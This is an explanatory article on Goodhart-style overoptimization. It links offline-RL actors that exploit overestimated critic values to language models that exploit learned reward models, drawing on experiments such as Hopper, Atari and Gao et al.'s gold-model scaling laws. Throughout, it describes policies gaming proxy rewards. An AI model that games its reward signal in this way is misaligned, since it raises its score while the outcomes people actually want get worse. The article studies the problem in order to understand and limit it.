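# Exploitation of learned critics in offline reinforcement learning as a case of Goodhart overoptimization

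## What are critics, reward models and overoptimization?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many of its methods train a network to predict how much reward an action will lead to, then shift the program's behavior toward the actions with the highest predictions. In robotics and game playing, this network is called a critic. Language models are trained with a similar network, called a reward model, which scores a written response by how much people would probably like it. Both networks produce only estimates, and searching for the highest estimate tends to find ones that are too high. Researchers call it overoptimization when the search goes so far that the score keeps rising while the real results get worse.

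### Policies, returns and the Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalized as Markov decision processes. At each time step the learner takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and the action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and running out of charge gives a reward of −3.

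A policy, also known as an actor, is the rule that chooses actions: for each state it assigns a probability to every available action. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. The learner tries to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

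The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Every policy has its own Q. The Bellman equation ties the value of one action to the values of the actions that come after it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E[…] is the average over possible values of s′ and a′.

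In an example from the same chapter, a policy on a five-by-five grid moves north, south, east or west with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. No move from the central cell earns an immediate reward. The values of the neighboring cells, meaning the expected returns from there on, are 2.3 to the north, 0.4 to the east, −0.4 to the south and 0.7 to the west. A move north is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07, a move east 0.36, a move south −0.36 and a move west 0.63. Their average is 0.675, which rounds to the 0.7 that the chapter gives for the central cell. A learner with the values of these four moves could beat the random policy by always going north from the center.

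One can solve the equations exactly for a small grid, but a robot with a camera has far too many states, so engineers train a network, called the critic, to approximate Q. The training data are recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each transition, the algorithm computes a target equal to the reward plus γ times the critic's current estimate for the next state, then adjusts the critic slightly to bring its output closer to that target. Training the critic on targets that include its own estimates for later states is called bootstrapping.

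Actor-critic methods alternate between this step and a second one, which raises the probability of actions that the critic scores highly. In the generic version given in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the second step takes states from the stored data but samples actions from the current policy, so the critic must score actions that may not appear in the data. Alternating the two steps improves the policy until it is optimal when a table holds the exact values, but this is not guaranteed when a network approximates them.

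### Learning from a fixed dataset

Ordinary reinforcement learning is online, meaning the policy keeps acting while it learns. If the critic scores a bad action too highly, the policy will eventually try that action and get less reward than the critic predicted, and the new data will lower the critic's estimate.

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm must produce the best policy it can from a fixed set of transitions, without collecting new data. The rule that produced the data is called the behavior policy. It may be a person, an older program or a mixture of several, and the algorithm need not know what it was. Levine and colleagues mention medical treatment as a natural application, because the records of past patients contain physicians' decisions and nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on new patients. The probabilities of moving between states are also unknown.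 *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the algorithm must estimate them from the dataset and therefore solves an estimated Bellman equation.

Offline reinforcement learning aims to improve on the behavior policy, which produced the data. A new policy that only repeats the data can't do this except by luck, so it has to act differently somewhere. Levine and colleagues describe the problem as answering "what if" questions. The accuracy of the answers depends partly on coverage, or how well the dataset represents the actions the new policy would take.

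The disadvantage of a fixed dataset appears even in an artificially easy case, where every recorded state comes with the correct action and the policy only has to imitate it. If the policy errs in a fraction ε of the states in the data, the best general bound on its mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the learner can collect correct answers in the states it actually reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one mistake, ignoring constant factors. These are worst cases, and imitation is simpler than learning from rewards, but they give an idea of how much collecting corrections can help.

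### Reward models

A language model that writes text also fits the framework of states and actions. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, take the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. The transition is trivial, since the new token is added to the end of the text. The reward is missing, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary.

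Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned score as the reward. Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on example responses, which usually also serves as the reference policy against which they later measure drift. The model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of these comparisons. The reward model is typically another language model with an output layer that produces a single number.

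The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points about 88 percent. The network is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). If the preferred response is 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it is 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

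The formula uses only the differences between scores. If every score for a prompt were 50 higher, the scores would explain the same choices equally well, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which both responses in a pair are sampled from the fine-tuned starting model. The comparisons therefore show which of two fairly typical responses people like better, but they contain little direct evidence about text that the starting model would almost never write.

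### The RLHF objective and KL divergence

With the reward model in place, training turns to the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists what changes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the whole response counts as one action, no further state follows and no discounting applies. In this one-step form the second term of the Bellman equation drops out, and the value of a response is simply its expected reward. The policy also starts from a capable model, where a robot's policy often starts from random weights, so training has something to lose. For this reason the objective contains a penalty on drift:

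maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected learned reward of responses from the policy π. The second is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy π_ref, multiplied by a number β the developers choose.

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) is the average log-ratio between two policies' probabilities, taken under the first. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes each half the time, and the trained policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The divergence is

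0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. The measure isn't symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the same example gives 0.511. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy is equally likely to produce either, and the reward model scores A one point above B. The best policy then produces A about 88 percent of the time with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99 percent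 of the time with β = 0.1. With a small β, a one-point lead is therefore enough to make the policy produce A almost every time, whether or not A is actually better.

Some work replaces the penalty with a fixed budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximizes the learned reward subject to a KL divergence of at most K. The trade-off is the same, and the budget form makes it easy to ask how far the policy can move before the reward model stops being useful.

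RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no model of human preferences. Lambert still considers RLHF central to the stage that tunes a model to human preferences, especially on style.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law came later and holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. In machine learning, the measure is the proxy, the score that training maximizes, which stands in for the true objective.

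Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the effect its usual name in this literature in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They apply Goodhart's law to proxies that come from "static learned models" and call it overoptimization when optimizing such a proxy too much harms the true objective. Aouad and colleagues define it more precisely, as the regime in which increasing the proxy further strictly lowers the true reward.

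A proxy can overestimate true value without any overoptimization in this sense. Suppose that a policy's average proxy score goes from 1 to 2 to 3 during training, while the true value of its responses goes from 1 to 1.6 to 1.3. After the first stretch the proxy score is already too high, but the true value has still improved. Overoptimization begins somewhere in the second stretch. The training score doesn't reveal the problem because, as Lambert notes, it keeps rising while performance on the tasks people care about eventually falls. He also reports a looser use of the word, for the general impression that too much RLHF makes a model worse. Identifying overoptimization in the narrower sense requires tracking both the proxy and some measurement of the true objective. Collecting enough human judgments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and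 trained smaller proxies on its preference labels. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

A critic in offline reinforcement learning looks like another proxy of this type. It stands in for the true expected return, and the actor is trained to find actions with high critic values. The algorithm also uses the critic on actions that differ from those it was trained on. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) locates this mismatch in the training targets, which use actions from the learned policy even though the critic has been trained only on actions from the behavior policy. A reward model has a similar problem once the language model's responses have drifted from the ones that people compared.

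If a learned critic values the southern neighbor in the grid at 2.6 instead of its true value of −0.4, a move south scores 0.9 × 2.6 = 2.34, which beats 2.07 for a move north. An actor that switches from north to south raises its score by 0.27, but the true value of its move drops from 2.07 to −0.36. The arithmetic is the same if a reward model replaces the critic and two responses replace the two moves.

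The match is less obvious once training has run for a while, because a critic usually keeps learning alongside the actor, from targets that include its own estimates, whereas the reward model in Gao and colleagues' definition is fixed. The claim to be tested is that an actor that maximizes an inaccurate critic still behaves like a policy that maximizes an imperfect reward model.

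## How does an actor exploit its critic in offline RL?

In offline RL, the actor can choose actions that are missing from the fixed dataset used to train the critic. It can settle on those whose values the critic overestimates. Bootstrapping then propagates the overestimate to the values of earlier states, and the agent collects no new data to correct it.

### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a critic gives to unfamiliar actions. The error enters through the training target r + γQ(s′, a′), in which the current actor picks a′. If the dataset contains nothing like a′ in s′, no observed reward constrains Q(s′, a′), and its value depends on how the network generalizes from other actions.

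Missing data are the most obvious source of the error, but Fujimoto and colleagues name two more. If transitions are random, a few recorded outcomes can misrepresent the true probabilities. The training loss also weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the critic may fit common actions well and the actor's preferred actions badly. Giving rare actions more weight helps only if the dataset contains examples of them.

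Their paper includes an example in which perfect data lead to a bad policy. There are two states and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in the first state earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy alternates, taking a₁ in the first state and a₀ in the second, and the dataset contains exactly these two moves. The learner is an older, kernel-based method that values an action by averaging over recorded examples of the same action in similar states. Since it has only one example of each action, it gives each action the same value in both states, about 50.3 for a₁ and 49.7 for a₀ with γ = 0.99. These values are correct for the recorded moves, but a policy that picks the higher-valued action also takes a₁ in the second state, where it earns nothing.

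### How the search selects positive errors

Extrapolation errors can go in either direction. The actor learns to favor unfamiliar actions whose values are overestimated and to avoid those whose values are underestimated, at worst missing a good action. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) illustrates this with one recorded action and two unrecorded ones. The network overestimates the value of one of the unrecorded actions, so taking the maximum selects it.

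When there are only a few possible actions, the algorithm can compare the critic's estimates for all of them directly. A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so the actor is usually a second network, and training adjusts its weights in the direction that raises the critic's output. Training does this whether the higher output reflects a real increase in value or an error in the critic.

Suppose all the actions in a state have the same true value, and the critic's estimate of each is that value plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56σ for 2 actions, 1.54σ for 10 and 2.51σ for 100. This selection bias, or maximization bias, grows slowly with the number of actions but in direct proportion to σ, so a few poorly estimated actions can produce a larger bias than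 many well-estimated ones.

When the actions differ in quality, the bias can make the actor choose a worse one. Suppose a recorded action has a true value of 10 and negligible error, while 100 unrecorded actions each have a true value of 8 and errors with σ = 2. The highest estimate among the unrecorded actions averages 8 + 2.51 × 2 = 13.0. If the actor switches to that action, the estimated value rises by about 3 but the true value falls by 2. With σ = 0.5, the average highest estimate is only 9.3, and the actor usually stays with the recorded action. The outcome depends on the size of the errors relative to the true differences between actions.

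Assuming independent errors overstates the bias, because a network gives similar actions similar estimates. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to about 1.25σ for 100 actions. A continuous range of actions also has no definite number of candidates, so these figures explain the direction of the error but don't predict its size for a particular robot.

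Online methods also have maximization bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the offline problem as a version of the same overestimation, made harder because the selected action may lie outside the dataset. In the arithmetic above, this means the actor can select actions with a much larger σ.

### How bootstrapping spreads the error

An overestimate in one state raises the training targets for the actions that lead there. Suppose the selected action in every state is overrated by δ more than the recorded actions are, and let e be the excess in the recorded actions' values once training has settled. The next state contributes an excess of e + δ, discounted by γ, so

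e = γ(e + δ), which gives e = γδ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the excess is 9δ. With γ = 0.99, the value Fujimoto and colleagues used, it grows to 99δ, reaching about 9.5δ after 10 rounds of updates and 63δ after 100. If the actor chooses among 10 equally good actions with σ = 1, δ is 1.54 and the final excess is about 152.

An equal excess everywhere wouldn't change which action looks best, but unequal excesses can. Suppose δ is 0.1 in one part of the environment and 0.2 in another. The accumulated excesses are then 9.9 and 19.8. If the second part is actually worse by 5 points, the critic still rates it higher, so the actor favors the part where the critic is less accurate.

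Errors in the same direction also accumulate faster than random ones. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed policy that follows a single path. The Bellman residual at each step is the critic's value minus the sum of the reward and the critic's value at the next step. Without discounting, the critic's total error at any point on the path equals the sum of the residuals from there to the end. Random residuals partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over 400 steps with residuals of size 0.1, the typical error is about 2. If all the residuals are positive, as selection tends to make them, the error is 40. Discounting limits the accumulation to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

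Xu and colleagues conclude that a small training loss doesn't guarantee accurate values. The offline case is worse, because the loss covers only recorded actions, while the relevant residuals lie along the actor's path. In the model with a constant δ, the critic fits every recorded target exactly and still overrates the recorded actions by 99δ.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the accumulation of critic errors separately from the problem of missing data. They built a chain of states in which one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start, and gave two algorithms data that covered the whole chain. One algorithm used the critic's estimate after every step, and the other added up 64 recorded rewards before using it. As the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's performance fell faster. On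 four difficult simulated robot tasks, none of four standard offline methods (one of them pure imitation) solved every task, even with a billion transitions. Park and colleagues had removed most of the mismatch between data and policy, so their results are evidence that long chains of estimates hurt performance by themselves, but they don't measure how often actors exploit unfamiliar actions.

The formula γδ/(1 − γ) has a finite limit, but in practice the estimates sometimes grow without bound. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of neural networks. Raising the value of a recorded action also raises the values of similar actions, possibly including the overrated one that produced the high target, and the next target is then even higher. To add this loop to the model, suppose that each point added to the recorded actions' values adds κ points to the overrated action's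 value. The excess becomes γδ/(1 − γκ) if γκ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a κ of 1.005 roughly doubles the excess to 196δ, and any κ above about 1.01 makes it grow without bound. The actor strengthens the loop because inflated targets can teach it to choose the bad action more often (*SMAC*, 2026).

### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for this failure in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward, using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. In each of three experiments, one agent collected data and a second, with its own random starting weights, learned only from that data. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds. To check the critic, they took 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the current policy from each until the episode ended, and compared the actual returns with the critic's estimates.

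In the first experiment, called final buffer, the first agent trained for a million steps with large random noise added to its actions, which produced a varied dataset. The second agent then learned from all of this data. Its value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed much worse than the first agent.

In the concurrent experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and trained at the same time on the same growing dataset. Only the first agent acted in the environment, with a smaller amount of noise. It learned to hop, and its value estimates stayed stable. The second agent performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Since the first agent learned the task from the same data, a general shortage of data can't explain the second agent's poor performance.

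The likely explanation is that the two critics make different mistakes. When the first agent's critic overrates an action, that agent tries it, and the lower-than-predicted reward goes into the shared record, where it helps correct the error. The second agent's critic overrates other actions, which neither agent tries, so its errors go uncorrected.

For the imitation experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues trained 15 agents, picked the best five as experts and recorded a million transitions from each. A second agent trained on an expert's transitions soon moved to actions that the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn, even though it only had to do what the data showed. Copying the recorded actions directly worked best on this task. The expert data contained a good policy but few examples of bad actions, so the critic had little basis for giving bad actions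 low values.

A smaller test in the same paper supports this reading. DDPG learned to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-joint arm from only 5,000 steps of completely random behavior. The random data were poor demonstrations, but these tasks are small enough for random behavior to cover most of the possible states and actions. For an algorithm that maximizes a critic, coverage can matter more than the quality of the recorded behavior. Coverage is hard to achieve, though, and even the million noisy steps in Final buffer weren't enough for Hopper.

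### Passive learning on Atari games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent design on 57 Atari games. Their agents used Double DQN, which has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest estimated value. An active agent played while a passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average.

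Strong, growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games, so it can't explain most of the failures. To test the role of bootstrapping directly, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets instead of its own. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but the performance gap shrank only slightly.

A second design removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent, made a copy and froze the original, which kept playing to produce data for the copy to train on. The copy began with a nearly optimal policy, but its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. The decline also occurred when they trained the copy only to predict the returns in the data, without bootstrapping. Its predictions were good for the actions that the frozen agent usually took and poor for the others.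 Because the copy chose the action with the highest prediction, these errors were enough to make it play badly.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. Their results separate two problems that occurred together in Hopper. Errors that accumulate through bootstrapping can make value estimates absurdly large, but selecting among poorly estimated actions can ruin a policy even when the values look reasonable.

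Other changes to the setup suggest the same problem with the data. When the active agent acted more randomly, the data included more of the alternatives, and the passive agent performed better relative to the active one. Storing more past data mostly delayed the decline. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training was not the cause.

The most direct evidence that online data corrects the critic's errors comes from experiments that let the second agent play as well. When 10 to 20 percent of its training data came from its own play, the gap became much smaller, and when half did, the gap disappeared. The agent's own experience helps because it covers the actions that its critic overrates. Fujimoto and colleagues add that overrating actions may even be useful in online learning, since it leads the policy to try unfamiliar ones.

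### Stronger search and recent methods

If actors fail because they select actions that the critic overestimates, a better search for high estimates may produce worse behavior. *Policy Agnostic RL* (Mark, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of this. Its method samples several actions from a policy already trained on the data, keeps those that the critic scores highest, and improves each with a few small steps up the critic's gradient. Because the search starts from that policy's actions, it stays fairly close to recorded behavior.

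For comparison, Mark and colleagues substituted the cross-entropy method (CEM), which they call a more powerful optimizer. CEM starts with random actions, scores them with the critic, keeps the best few, draws new candidates from a normal distribution fitted to those, and repeats. On simulated maze and kitchen tasks, the agent using CEM scored at or near zero after offline training. Their own method scored between 59 and 88 on these kinds of tasks. They found that the critic greatly overestimated the values of CEM's actions, even though it had been trained with Cal-QL, an algorithm that lowers estimates for actions outside the data.

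The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search strength, because CEM also started its search from different points than the other method. CEM also chose the actions for its critic's training targets, so the two critics weren't identical. Still, the result shows that a critic that supports good performance under a limited search can fail under a wider one. The CEM agent improved once it could collect new experience, but it still performed much worse than the other method.

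*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing several ways of using the critic's gradient to steer a policy's actions. One method, which evaluates the gradient at points outside the data, produced the actions farthest from the dataset. These actions exploited the critic and performed poorly. Sampling several actions from the policy and keeping the one with the highest estimated value worked well, even though this also maximizes the critic's estimate.

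Popular methods limit critic exploitation by keeping the policy near the data or by lowering value estimates elsewhere, but it remains an active research problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still describes overestimation as a serious difficulty, and improves two existing algorithms by choosing less uncertain actions during training. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without keeping the policy near the data or lowering estimates. Its algorithm learns several possible models of the environment and trains the policy on simulated experience. It needed long simulations to control overestimation, plausibly because simulated rewards then replace most of the critic's contribution. After 300 steps at γ = 0.99, the critic's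 estimate has a weight of only about 5 percent. With simulations of several hundred steps, the algorithm was competitive with leading conservative methods, but it then had to limit the errors that build up in the simulated environment.

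## How does a language model exploit its reward model?

A language model exploits its reward model by shifting toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers can check a robot's critic by running the policy. For text, the standard check is the gold-model experiment, which uses a large reward model in place of human judges.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as their gold model. The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labeled the response that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized responses against one proxy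 at a time, using the gold model only to measure the result.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared two ways of optimizing against a proxy reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. This does not change the policy's weights, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original the paper calculates as ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The second method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights in small steps. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

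An appendix to the conference version lists the responses that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, the top one was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it was a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues note that single questions are noisy and the trend is clear only in averages. The pothole sentence's gold score, which is higher than the correct answer's, also suggests that the gold model makes errors in scoring riddles.

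The design probably understates the problem because a proxy can match the gold model more easily than it can match people. Gao and colleagues expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model. The experiment also leaves out cases where human labelers choose a response that merely looks good.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the rise and fall of the average gold score. They measure the policy's distance from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average score to zero:

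best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

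Here is an example with invented coefficients. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2. This is a divergence of 4 nats, which comes from choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from 22,000 responses raises the divergence to 9 nats and lowers the gold score to 0.6. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, a divergence of 20 nats. At 148 nats, the gold score has fallen back to its starting value.

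The evidence for the best-of-n formula is better than the evidence for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, and it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

KL divergence is also not directly comparable between the two methods. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert interprets the graphs as showing that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much of it. A policy can increase its divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither score. The two methods' gold scores look more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

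Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting a response whose proxy score is 2 points above average then gives an expected gold score 1 point above average. Harder selection keeps raising the expected gold score, though only half as fast as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the relation between the two scores has to change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens when responses become unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen policies write overlong answers in other experiments, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

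The gold score doesn't always fall, at least within the range an experiment covers. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used a simple learned scorer to select short computer programs. The gold score rose and then fell in a toy language of six commands, but only plateaued in a larger one.

### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size and account for the whole improvement with a smaller β. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small change in β can move it a long way. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.55. A developer who misjudged β by a quarter would therefore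 stop training far from the peak.

Training on more comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Averaged across proxy sizes, the loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same number, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

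Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40 percent when M increases 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this highest score,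 compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Because ln M explained 99.0 percent, the exact formula remains uncertain, but more comparisons clearly bring diminishing returns.

The pattern held when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates KL-penalized training. But they didn't train a policy, and training can produce responses that would hardly ever appear among 8,192 samples.

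### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty keeps the policy near familiar responses, which should help if the proxy fails on unfamiliar ones. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the weight. A penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against distance, much as stopping training early would.

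In the invented reinforcement learning example, a penalty that holds the policy at a divergence of 20 nats gives a gold score of 0.90, the highest for any penalty weight. A stronger penalty that holds it at 4 nats gives 0.72, and a weaker one that lets it reach 64 nats gives 0.67. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions. The researchers didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

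A small divergence does not guarantee safety from overoptimization. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent while its proxy reward rose, at an estimated divergence below 0.01 nats. The test was small, so this result is only a rough indication.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with β again the weight of the KL penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

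r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The resulting loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference policy. The log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy acts as an implicit reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. As the models diverged further from the reference policy, their win rate rose and then fell. With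 weak penalties, performance often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when win rates replaced gold scores. A quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than its logarithmic term.

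DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new text, so the explanation must be somewhat different. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first two, with each winning once. If the reference policy gives these two equal probabilities, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, with which the policy would nearly always write the response that nobody has judged.

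They also trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task with three actions at each step. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In the summarization runs, a model's accuracy at predicting the recorded preferences had little relation to the quality of its summaries, so this standard training measure was not a useful warning sign. A version of DPO that corrected for length still overoptimized, so length was not the whole problem.

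### Reweighting the comparisons

If the reward model fails because the policy's responses have changed, one remedy is to retrain it on comparisons of the new responses, though new human labels are expensive. Suppose the policy moves a distance d/k under each of k reward models in turn, all with the same α and β. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that the final gold score would be βd ln k higher than with a single reward model, but they didn't test this prediction.

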